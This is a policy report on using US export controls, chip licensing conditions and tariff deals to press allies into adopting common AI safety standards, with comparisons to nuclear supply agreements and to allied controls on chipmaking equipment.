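# US export controls and trade policy as tools for coordinating AI safety standards among allies

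## The legal tools and what counts as a safety standard

American companies design most of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and they build many of the strongest AI models. Much of the world, including close allies, buys both. Exporters need the US government's permission for some of these sales, and the government can set conditions for granting it. Washington has used that power repeatedly on AI chips since 2022. It is less clear whether it could also use that power to get allies to adopt common rules for building and testing AI safely, because Congress wrote none of the relevant laws for that purpose. The main export statute dates from 2018 and covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and the tariff statutes are older.

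On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves earlier regulations as they stand (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The new term covers exactly the systems that the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, so the change of name did not widen or narrow any export rule (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so official documents from late 2026 use both terms.

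### What the 2018 Act allows

The Export Control Reform Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) chapter, requires the President to control exports and assigns the daily work to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Commerce consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on this work.

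Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, officials may use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary to protect national security or significantly further foreign policy. The purposes Congress listed include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing serious disruption of critical infrastructure, preserving US military superiority and protecting human rights. Requiring foreign developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons would easily fit that list, but requiring a hiring model to treat job applicants fairly would have to rely on the human rights clause. The hiring requirement would also be hard to reconcile with an instruction in the same passage to concentrate on technologies that could pose a serious threat to national security.

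In the Act, Congress also declared that controls work best when several countries apply them, and that the United States gains less from acting alone on items that buyers can easily find elsewhere. It told the President to seek matching controls from other governments. If the State Department proposes an emerging technology for a multilateral control list and the other members have not added it after three years, US agencies may reconsider whether to keep controlling it alone.

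### One shipment, step by step

Suppose an American distributor wants to send a thousand Nvidia H100s, chips widely used to train AI models, to a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates.

The distributor starts by classifying the chip. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List with ten categories, and each entry has a code. Goods that fall under the EAR but match no entry are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090, mainly on the basis of their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second at its peak, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is handling. The doubling is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its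 TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 16,000. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels out that gain. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at 4,800.

Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination and on who owns the buyer. Under the country lists that BIS adopted in October 2023, H100s going to Germany or Japan need no licence on grounds of destination alone, while H100s going to the Emirates or China do. H100s going to a data centre in Germany need a licence if its parent company has its headquarters in China.

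The distributor must then consider who the customer is and what they plan to do. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and people whom US officials regard as a threat, and selling them even ordinary goods can require a licence. Certain end uses, such as work on missiles or chemical weapons, also require a licence.

In this example the destination alone is enough to require a licence, so the distributor applies to BIS. Congress barred any application fee and set a non-binding goal that officials generally decide within 30 days. Reviewers must consider the effect on the US defence industry, for instance whether the sale would leave the Pentagon short of something it is likely to buy. They can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, and under the U.S. Code those conditions may bind foreign parties as well as American ones.

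This last power matters most for spreading standards. A buyer who breaks a licence condition violates the EAR, and Commerce can suspend or revoke the licence. The obligations also follow the chips, so the Emirati company may need permission again to ship them to a third country or transfer them to another user within the UAE.

### Foreign factories, foreign employees and single companies

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control items made outside the United States. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, for example, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it in Taiwan and can ship it from there without it ever entering the United States. The rule puts a foreign-made item under the EAR if it is going to a destination or user that the rule covers and is either the direct product of certain US technology or software or made in a plant that is itself such a product.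 Because chip designers everywhere rely on American design software and chip factories rely on American machines, BIS can write the rule to cover chips that no American company helped design. Allied governments have an interest in how BIS uses the rule because the companies that must comply are often based in their countries.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Act defines this release as an export, and the EAR treat it as an export to that person's own country. An engineer in Texas on a work visa counts as a foreign person, but a permanent resident does not. The rule is hard to apply to AI models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the leading American models usually run on servers in the United States and that customers abroad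 reach them over the internet. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stay on those servers. Lawyers and officials have not settled whether using such a model amounts to receiving controlled technology.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly don't cover published information and software, which is one reason these controls have so far not applied to models whose weights anyone can download.

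The third and quickest instrument is the is-informed letter. The Act lets Commerce tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export now needs a licence, without public rulemaking. Competitors and allied governments may learn of the letter only from the press. In June 2026, Commerce used one to restrict two models made by the AI company Anthropic. These letters let officials act faster but make the system less predictable, and Congress also asked for predictability.

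### Tariffs and trade deals

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and a president can impose tariffs only where Congress has delegated that power. The table sets out the delegations President Trump has used in his second term, based largely on *Who Holds The Power?* (2026), a guide by the law firm MLT Aikins.

| Power | Who investigates first | Limits | Position in early December 2026 |
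|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Commerce, on whether imports threaten national security | No end date | In use; courts rarely question the security finding |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | US Trade Representative, on unfair foreign practices | Four years, renewable | In use; a challenge is before the Court of International Trade |
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Nobody | 15% at most, for 150 days | The 10% worldwide tariff ran out in July; an appeal over its legality continues |
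| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | Nobody | Only against countries that discriminate against US trade | First used in 2026, against Canada; a lawsuit began in October |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Nobody | Requires a declared emergency | No longer available for tariffs |

The biggest change, shown in the last row, came on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the emergency powers law does not authorise tariffs. The case, which ASIL summarises, concerned duties that had reached 145% on some Chinese goods and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that the government had to send refunds to importers.

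The ruling changed the procedure more than the rates. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative, the President's chief trade negotiator, proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies. According to Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), the European Union, Japan and South Korea would face 15%, the same as under the old tariffs, and Taiwan's rate would fall from 20% to 15%. Under Section 301, however, the government has to investigate, publish findings and hold hearings before it acts, so a president can no longer threaten an ally with a tariff and impose it the next day. A tariff that has gone through those steps should be harder to overturn in court.

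National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that the proposed tariff rate could rise to 20% for the EU and Japan, and to 25% for South Korea and Taiwan, if Washington judges consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) counts more than 20 partners that responded to the 2025 tariffs by opening their markets or striking deals. In such talks, the Trade Representative can threaten action under Section 301, and the Commerce Department can threaten it under Section 232. Taiwan's vice-premier, quoted in UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*, said Taiwan had secured tariff-free entry for a quota of chips and a 15% tariff ceiling beyond it, alongside $250 billion of planned Taiwanese investment in the United States. In principle, a negotiator could seek changes to an ally's AI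 laws in the same way.

AI chips have largely avoided tariffs. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* lists servers, chips and most chipmaking machines among the November exemptions. A 25% duty under Section 232 has applied to a narrow group of advanced chips since January 2026, but the White House exempted those bound for American data centres. The duty mainly affects chips such as Nvidia's H200 that pass through the United States on their way to China. Sellers of these chips must also deal with export licensing, according to the National Law Review. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a further chip tariff that would spare companies producing in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). By late November the administration had not announced it.

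### Where the leverage comes from, and its limits

US companies are strongest at the two ends of the AI supply chain. Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI processors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop most of the frontier models (the most capable at a given time). An ally that wants the best processors, cloud services or models will usually be dealing with a company subject to US law.

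The middle of the chip supply chain is mostly abroad. BIS found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs (quoted in Cassidy Levy Kent, *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*). Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculated that the country imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, nearly all of it untaxed because of the data-centre exemption. TSMC makes the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print their circuits, Japanese companies supply other equipment and materials, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the memory that sits beside the processor. A heavy tariff on these imports would raise the cost of America's own data centres, which probably explains the exemptions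 better than concern for allies does. It also gives some leverage to the governments that Washington might want to press.

The Commerce Department refuses some sales of American AI and promotes others. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the balance between security and export competitiveness as a problem that has troubled Congress and the executive for decades. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete American AI systems, an order the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists among that year's achievements, and Commerce runs the resulting programme. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. When Commerce sets a condition on a chip sale, an outsider cannot assume that the condition reflects a judgement about risk,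 because it may reflect a wish to complete the sale.

### Safety standards and security standards

Officials often mention "AI safety" and "AI security" in the same sentence, but the two involve different requirements for companies. A safety standard sets requirements for how a developer tests, builds or releases a model so that the model does not cause serious harm. President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, which Trump has since revoked, moved towards such a standard by calling for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. A security standard requires companies to keep chips, model weights or computing power away from thieves, smugglers and forbidden users. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, contained several security standards, including protections that foreign data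 centres would have had to adopt in return for large numbers of chips.

A company can meet security standards without meeting safety standards, and vice versa. A data centre with guards, cameras and a perfect inventory of its chips may be used to train a model that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities, while a developer that tests its model carefully may store the weights where a competent hacker could copy them. The two kinds of standard are linked, because a thief who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards. One argument for treating security conditions as a first step towards safety rests on this link, but those conditions are not enough on their own.

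Some measures are hard to classify. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before release; earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order resembles a safety standard because early access affects how a company releases a model, but it mainly concerns cybersecurity and compliance is voluntary.

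For each tool, the sections below describe what US officials demanded of a foreign buyer or an ally and assess whether meeting the demand would have made a model less likely to cause harm or only harder for a rival to obtain.

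## How control over supply could spread safety rules

A government whose companies make something that other countries need can block its sale, leave it to the market or allow it with conditions. Sam Winter-Levy called these options control, diffusion and leverage in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment article on AI exports, based on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics. Winter-Levy admitted that the categories are crude, since one person can want controls on chips and oppose them on software. Only leverage aims to change how the buyer behaves, but it depends on control, because a supplier that could not refuse a sale would have nothing to bargain with.

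### Who favours which strategy

Supporters of control want to keep the best chips, the largest computing clusters and the weights of frontier models inside a small club. The club would include the countries that share intelligence most closely with the United States (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) and probably allies important to the chip supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Control appeals most to national security officials and to analysts who expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for it in a 2024 memo. On this view, if AI will soon help to design weapons, a data centre in a partly friendly country is a security risk, because the host government could steal the weights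 or seize the building.

There is also a safety argument for controlling supply. While a few American companies lead, they or their regulators can in principle slow development to allow time for testing. If exports help a third or fourth country reach the frontier, every developer has more rivals and less time to test.

Diffusion means selling widely and quickly. Chip companies that would lose sales under export controls favour it, as do investors such as Marc Andreessen and analysts who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Supporters point out that US controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors, and that Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British firms. They also expect early sales to last, because customers find it expensive to change cloud provider. The Foundation for American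 Innovation, another Washington think tank, goes further, arguing that the country whose chips and models become everyone's platform will gain leverage. On this view, a supplier that attaches strict terms too early gives up influence it would have had later.

Supporters of using this leverage disagree about what the US should ask for. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND research institute, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted Washington to ask only for AI-related conduct. Buyers might have to report AI incidents, set up a national AI safety institute, protect model weights from theft, check who rents computing power and keep a register of chips. Traditional foreign policy officials would ask for more, such as a break with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, votes at the United Nations, or access for the US military.

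These demands draw on the same bargaining power. A negotiator who has used it to win a military base has less left when asking for model testing. Even the narrower list consists largely of security standards. The incident reports and safety institutes on that list bear most directly on whether a model is safe to release.

Winter-Levy judged that the Biden administration was moving towards using chips as leverage. He thought the Trump administration was unlikely to use them to spread safety norms, but might well use them to win economic and diplomatic concessions. The AI Diffusion Rule followed within weeks. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to formalise the use of AI exports as leverage. A later Carnegie article (2025) urged the Trump administration to keep some system of country tiers and to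 use chips in deals with states that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing.

### Hubs that a government can watch and close

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained where this kind of power comes from in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks of trade, finance and communication tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (in Farrell and Newman's terms, the panopticon effect) and cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to send payment instructions. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 American pressure and a European Union regulation led the company to disconnect Iranian banks.

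A supplier that wanted to spread AI safety rules would need to be able both to cut off access to its technology and to see who is using it. Chip licences let Washington cut off access, and the records that American cloud companies keep about their customers could help it see who is training large models. Farrell and Newman add that a government also needs institutions able to use its position. The Bureau of Industry and Security has decades of practice in refusing exports, but judging whether a foreign government supervises its AI developers properly is a different skill.

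Using a hub as a weapon also gives others a reason to build alternatives, as European governments did when they launched the Galileo satellites to avoid relying on American GPS.

### Four designs for conditional supply

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards for non-military frontier models, and each would write them into law and supervise its own developers. The organisation would check whether each government was doing so. Developers would not have to reveal trade secrets to international inspectors, and a government with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

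Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include an uncertified country's AI, and they could also stop sending that country specialised chips. Sanctions usually fail when each government leaves enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager, Kreps and Harack add in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the scheme and draw in others.

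Aviation already partly ties market access to safety rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, which barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States until Mexico amended its aviation law and regained the rating in 2023. This is good evidence that restricting access can change a country's safety law, at least where the standard already exists and the market is hard to replace. An import ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be harder to apply. A customs officer can tell which airline owns a plane but not whether a factory used an uncertified model to plan its production, and as more companies use AI, the ban would cover almost all imports.

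*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement that draws on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would promise to regulate frontier models that could cause a catastrophe, to share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise gain little, and to stop non-members from undercutting either of the first two promises. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities before release, and models without them would fall outside the agreement. Experts from a central body would inspect members, members would assess one another, and the most powerful members would continue to use their intelligence services and courts. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

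This scheme encourages countries to join by offering subsidised use of models, computing capacity or cash, rather than relying mainly on exclusion. O'Keefe notes that a country might collect the benefits and leave. Benefits that a supplier can switch off, such as access to a hosted model, therefore seem preferable to delivered chips or weights. O'Keefe suggests that the agreement might begin as a modern version of COCOM, the committee through which Western allies coordinated export controls in the Cold War. Members would add procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the strongest among them, including the United States.

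*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the nuclear model most closely. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries without safeguards agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set and monitor safeguards for frontier AI training. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by returning to compliance. The agreement would affect less than 1% of high-end chips.

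Belfield would build it in four stages:

1. Suppliers give each advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Auditors make random checks, and the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip.
3. Manufacturers build in features such as location checks.
4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the safety regime.

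Only the last stage requires buyers to do anything about the safety of their models. The three earlier stages would help catch smugglers even without the last one, so a government could stop after the third.

Belfield expects allies to join because a country that has regulated its own developers won't want a "compute haven" abroad to undercut it, much as governments dislike tax havens. The drawbacks include more smuggling and more investment in rival chips. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia might also resent being divided into trusted and untrusted states. Critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have long objected to a similar division.

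*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. It aims to stop the training of more capable general models, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than the runs behind some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

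The chip provisions support those limits. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Members would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The treaty's technical body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chip-making machinery, even between members, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, because a country that acquired the machines and then left the treaty could keep making chips for years. A group below the 16-H100 limit could still train a model, but it would need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

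This design would demand far more of an ally than the other three, since its companies could no longer build frontier models at all. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. But their draft removes one weakness of an American-led scheme by making China, the most likely alternative supplier, a joint enforcer.

Both Belfield's later stages and the draft treaty require a way to check remotely how chips are being used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical methods for this and found that the ones treaties need most are the least ready. Cloud companies already hold billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. The H100 has counters that record its calculations, but engineers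 designed them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. For now, inspectors would have to rely mostly on site visits and companies' own reports.

Limits on computing power also weaken with age. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the chips an ally already owns become more useful after its supply is cut off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a worldwide means of pausing dangerous training, suggests that experts lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. That keeps the written rule up to date, but with each reduction inspectors have to monitor more chips and smaller owners.

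### When an ally would comply

The proposals all assume that a country will accept safety rules to keep its supply. A small example with invented numbers shows when that should hold.

Suppose an ally values access to American chips and models at 100. In return, Washington asks it to require testing of frontier models, which would reduce the ally's benefit by 10 through expense, delay and lost freedom to set its own policy. If the ally refuses, its best alternative, perhaps a mix of Chinese chips, home-built systems and freely downloadable models, is worth 60. Complying leaves it with 90, so it complies.

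Now suppose the ally sees a 35% chance that Washington will cut it off even if it obeys. It still pays 10 for the testing but has only a 65% chance of receiving 100. Access is now worth 65 − 10 = 55, which is less than the alternative, so the ally leaves.

| Situation | Value of complying | Value of the alternative | The ally's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable supplier, cheap rule | 100 − 10 = 90 | 60 | Complies |
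| 35% chance of being cut off anyway | 65 − 10 = 55 | 60 | Leaves |
| Reliable supplier, better alternative | 100 − 10 = 90 | 95 | Leaves |
| Reliable supplier, expensive rule | 100 − 45 = 55 | 60 | Leaves |

The ally complies as long as the value of access, multiplied by the chance of keeping it, minus the cost of the rule, is greater than the value of the alternative. Suppose access is worth 100, the alternative is worth 60, and the rule costs 10. The ally then stops complying once the chance of a cut-off passes 30%. Unreliability also limits which rules the supplier can impose. A fully reliable supplier could impose a rule costing up to 40, but if the ally sees a 20% chance of a cut-off, the limit falls to 20. A supplier that keeps changing its policy can therefore spread only rules that cost little to follow.

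The calculation assumes that an ally cut off without warning is left with nothing, which is too harsh. If it could switch at once to the alternative worth 60, complying would be worth 76 even with the 35% risk, and it would stay. It leaves because it could go without supply for the years it takes to build a replacement. The obvious precaution is to keep a second supplier ready, which also makes the alternative better the next time Washington asks for something.

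The threat to withhold chips must also be credible. An ally that expects to receive the chips whether or not it complies has no reason to pay for testing. In the example, the ally refuses to comply if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that Washington will sell anyway. A government that also wants to promote exports will find it hard to convince allies that it would withhold chips.

Chinese alternatives to US chips and cloud services seem to be improving. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that China's progress in AI chips and its growing cloud business abroad may be leaving the US less time to secure partnerships in the Gulf. US limits on exporting strong encryption likewise left room for foreign products in the 1990s.

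The rule becomes harder for a country to accept as Washington attaches other demands to it. Testing a handful of frontier models is a small burden for a country that develops few of them. But the country may decide that access to chips isn't worth abandoning Huawei or changing a vote at the United Nations.

The US record on credibility is poor. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes recent US chip policy as inconsistent, with changes that disrupt industrial and AI planning in allied countries, especially the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. In an earlier case in the Gulf, described by Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment, Microsoft complained of long waits for licences to equip its partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company, even after G42 had reportedly sold its Chinese holdings and removed its Huawei equipment. Emirati sources said that Chinese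 officials used the delay to portray the United States as an unreliable partner.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has tied supply to conduct in this way for about seventy years. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies may not export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country until the two governments have a cooperation agreement. Since Congress tightened the terms in 1978, a partner without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers. It also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess what it receives, because either process can yield material for a bomb. If it tests a weapon or breaks its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

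A competing supplier can undermine such terms, as happened with India. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Congress passed the 1978 law, Washington asked for inspection of all Indian nuclear sites. India refused, and in 1982 France took over the fuel supply with Washington's agreement. Inspections continued at Tarapur, but the wider demand failed. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes most exporting countries, adopted the same demand as a common rule, which left India with far fewer potential suppliers. The group exempted India in 2008 at the urging of the United States, which by then wanted a closer partnership.

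Close allies also resisted terms that Washington tried to add to existing agreements. The 1978 law required the President to renegotiate those agreements, but European governments refused to give Washington a veto over reprocessing. Presidents waived the requirement for Europe year after year until a new agreement took effect in 1996, which gave the Europeans advance consent to reprocess. Washington had more leverage over South Korea, which depended on American troops as well as American reactors. In 1976, under pressure from Washington, South Korea dropped a plan to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which was willing to supply the plant but could not replace American military protection.

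More recent nuclear deals have varied with the customer's options. The UAE promised in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, then hired a South Korean consortium to build its reactors. Its agreement lets it seek new terms if the United States offers a neighbour something better. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains no binding promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and Saudi Arabia resisted making one for years while talking to Russian, Chinese and other vendors.

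Studies across many countries point to the same conclusion, although none isolates the effect of a supply condition from everything else in an alliance. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that buyers can play competing suppliers off against one another, and that restrictions work best when the great powers are not intense rivals. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) is more encouraging for Washington. It finds that once the 1978 law and similar measures made US sanctions credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way, because the countries still willing to start one despite the threat had little to lose.

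Supplying a technology under safety conditions can also spread the danger those conditions are meant to prevent. Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Part of this pattern may arise because governments already considering a bomb have reason to seek civilian help. The equivalent worry for AI is that chips sold under safety conditions remain useful after the buyer stops complying.

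The comparison between nuclear safeguards and AI is weakest on what inspectors would check. The IAEA can weigh material, and it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody has an equivalent measure for a safe model. O'Keefe calls the content of safety standards an open question, partly because researchers do not yet know how to control more capable systems reliably. O'Keefe adds that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Cutting off a country's chip supply would therefore do more damage to ordinary businesses than cutting off its enriched uranium.

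Cutting off chips would also take effect more slowly than cutting off nuclear fuel, because a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two while chips already delivered keep running. Belfield replies that new generations of chips arrive so quickly that a developer without them soon falls behind. That is persuasive for a company competing at the frontier but less so for one content to run last year's models. Suppliers can cut off hosted models and rented computing power the same day, but copied weights cannot be returned as fuel can.

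Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on a single company. Fewer governments would therefore have to agree on the terms for AI chips than for nuclear exports, although each would also have more power to refuse.

Finally, most allies had already promised under the NPT what the nuclear terms required, and an international agency existed to check that they complied. AI has no comparable shared promise or agency. The EU already imposes binding duties on developers of the largest models, which Ansari notes are those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The June 2026 US order, by contrast, lets American developers refuse to give the government early access to their models. Washington would need a binding standard at least as strict as the EU's before it could use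 chips to raise safety standards in Europe.

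## Common export controls among allies

Western governments began coordinating their controls on civilian technology in 1949 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Its members drew up common lists of goods that could strengthen the Soviet bloc's armed forces. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc generally needed the agreement of all the others, so the United States could veto an ally's sale.

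Each government enforced the lists itself, and some did it badly. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, was supplying the Soviet Union with nine-axis milling machines for submarine propellers. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the think tank CSIS, describes how pressure from the United States and other allies then led Japan to tighten its foreign trade law. Japan now uses the same law to control chip-making machines.

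COCOM closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a member. Each government remains free to decide what it sells. Members add items to the common list only by consensus and usually once a year, so a new entry can take three years. The founders agreed not to direct the arrangement against any state, which rules out a control aimed at China. The European Commission says Russia has blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Governments that want to control chips therefore put matching items on their national lists, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

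### The 2023 deal on chip-making machines

Few companies make the machines that advanced chip factories need. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. ASML and Nikon of Japan make an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Tokyo Electron competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research to sell machines that deposit and etch layers of material.

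The Dutch government has kept EUV machines from China since 2019. The first Trump administration reportedly persuaded it to do so by showing Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers of selling them. In a 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons.

In October 2022 BIS went much further on its own. It put advanced chips and chip-making machines on the Commerce Control List for China. It also required a licence for other goods under the EAR if they would help a factory in China make advanced chips (for processors, those made with a process of 16 nanometres or smaller). American citizens and companies needed a licence to support such a factory even if no American product was involved. BIS justified this last rule by saying that the work could contribute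 to weapons of mass destruction, a reading of the law that no ally shares.

American toolmakers now faced limits that their Dutch and Japanese competitors did not. One US official told Reuters that the US controls would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined. The three governments reportedly reached a deal in early 2023, and in March the Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls. Japan's covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July, and the Dutch controls followed in September.

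Chinese factories used the delay to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chip-making equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. An ally that announces a control months before enforcing it can increase sales of the goods it means to restrict.

The new controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch and Japanese engineers from supporting advanced factories in China, lead either ally to blacklist Chinese companies, or specifically restrict supplies to Chinese firms that make chip machinery. BIS normally refuses applications to sell controlled chips to China, whereas Japan reportedly did not plan to presume refusal. Neither ally named China as the target. Dutch officials decide case by case,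 weighing the product, its use, the customer and the destination.

The Netherlands and Japan later added more equipment to their controls. The Dutch government extended its licensing to older DUV machines in September 2024 and to some measuring and testing equipment from April 2025. In January 2025, Japan announced plans to add 21 items to its control list.

### What each ally has the power to control

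Allen and Goldston compared the laws of the main supplier countries as they stood in March 2025. All of these countries could restrict listed goods, but few could restrict particular companies or the work of their own citizens.

| Government | Can it add chips or equipment to its list alone? | Can it blacklist foreign companies? | Can it control its people's services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No, but member states can | Only through sanctions, which need unanimity | Only for mass-destruction weapons and certain military uses |
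| Netherlands | Yes, and it has | No | As the EU |
| Germany | Yes, and it has | No | As the EU |
| Japan | Yes, and it has | Yes, over mass-destruction weapons and some military uses | Only for mass-destruction weapons |
| South Korea | Possibly, since a 2024 amendment, if partner countries control the item | Only those under UN sanctions | Only for mass-destruction weapons |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of equipment for China | Yes | Not under its export law, though other laws restrict engineers |

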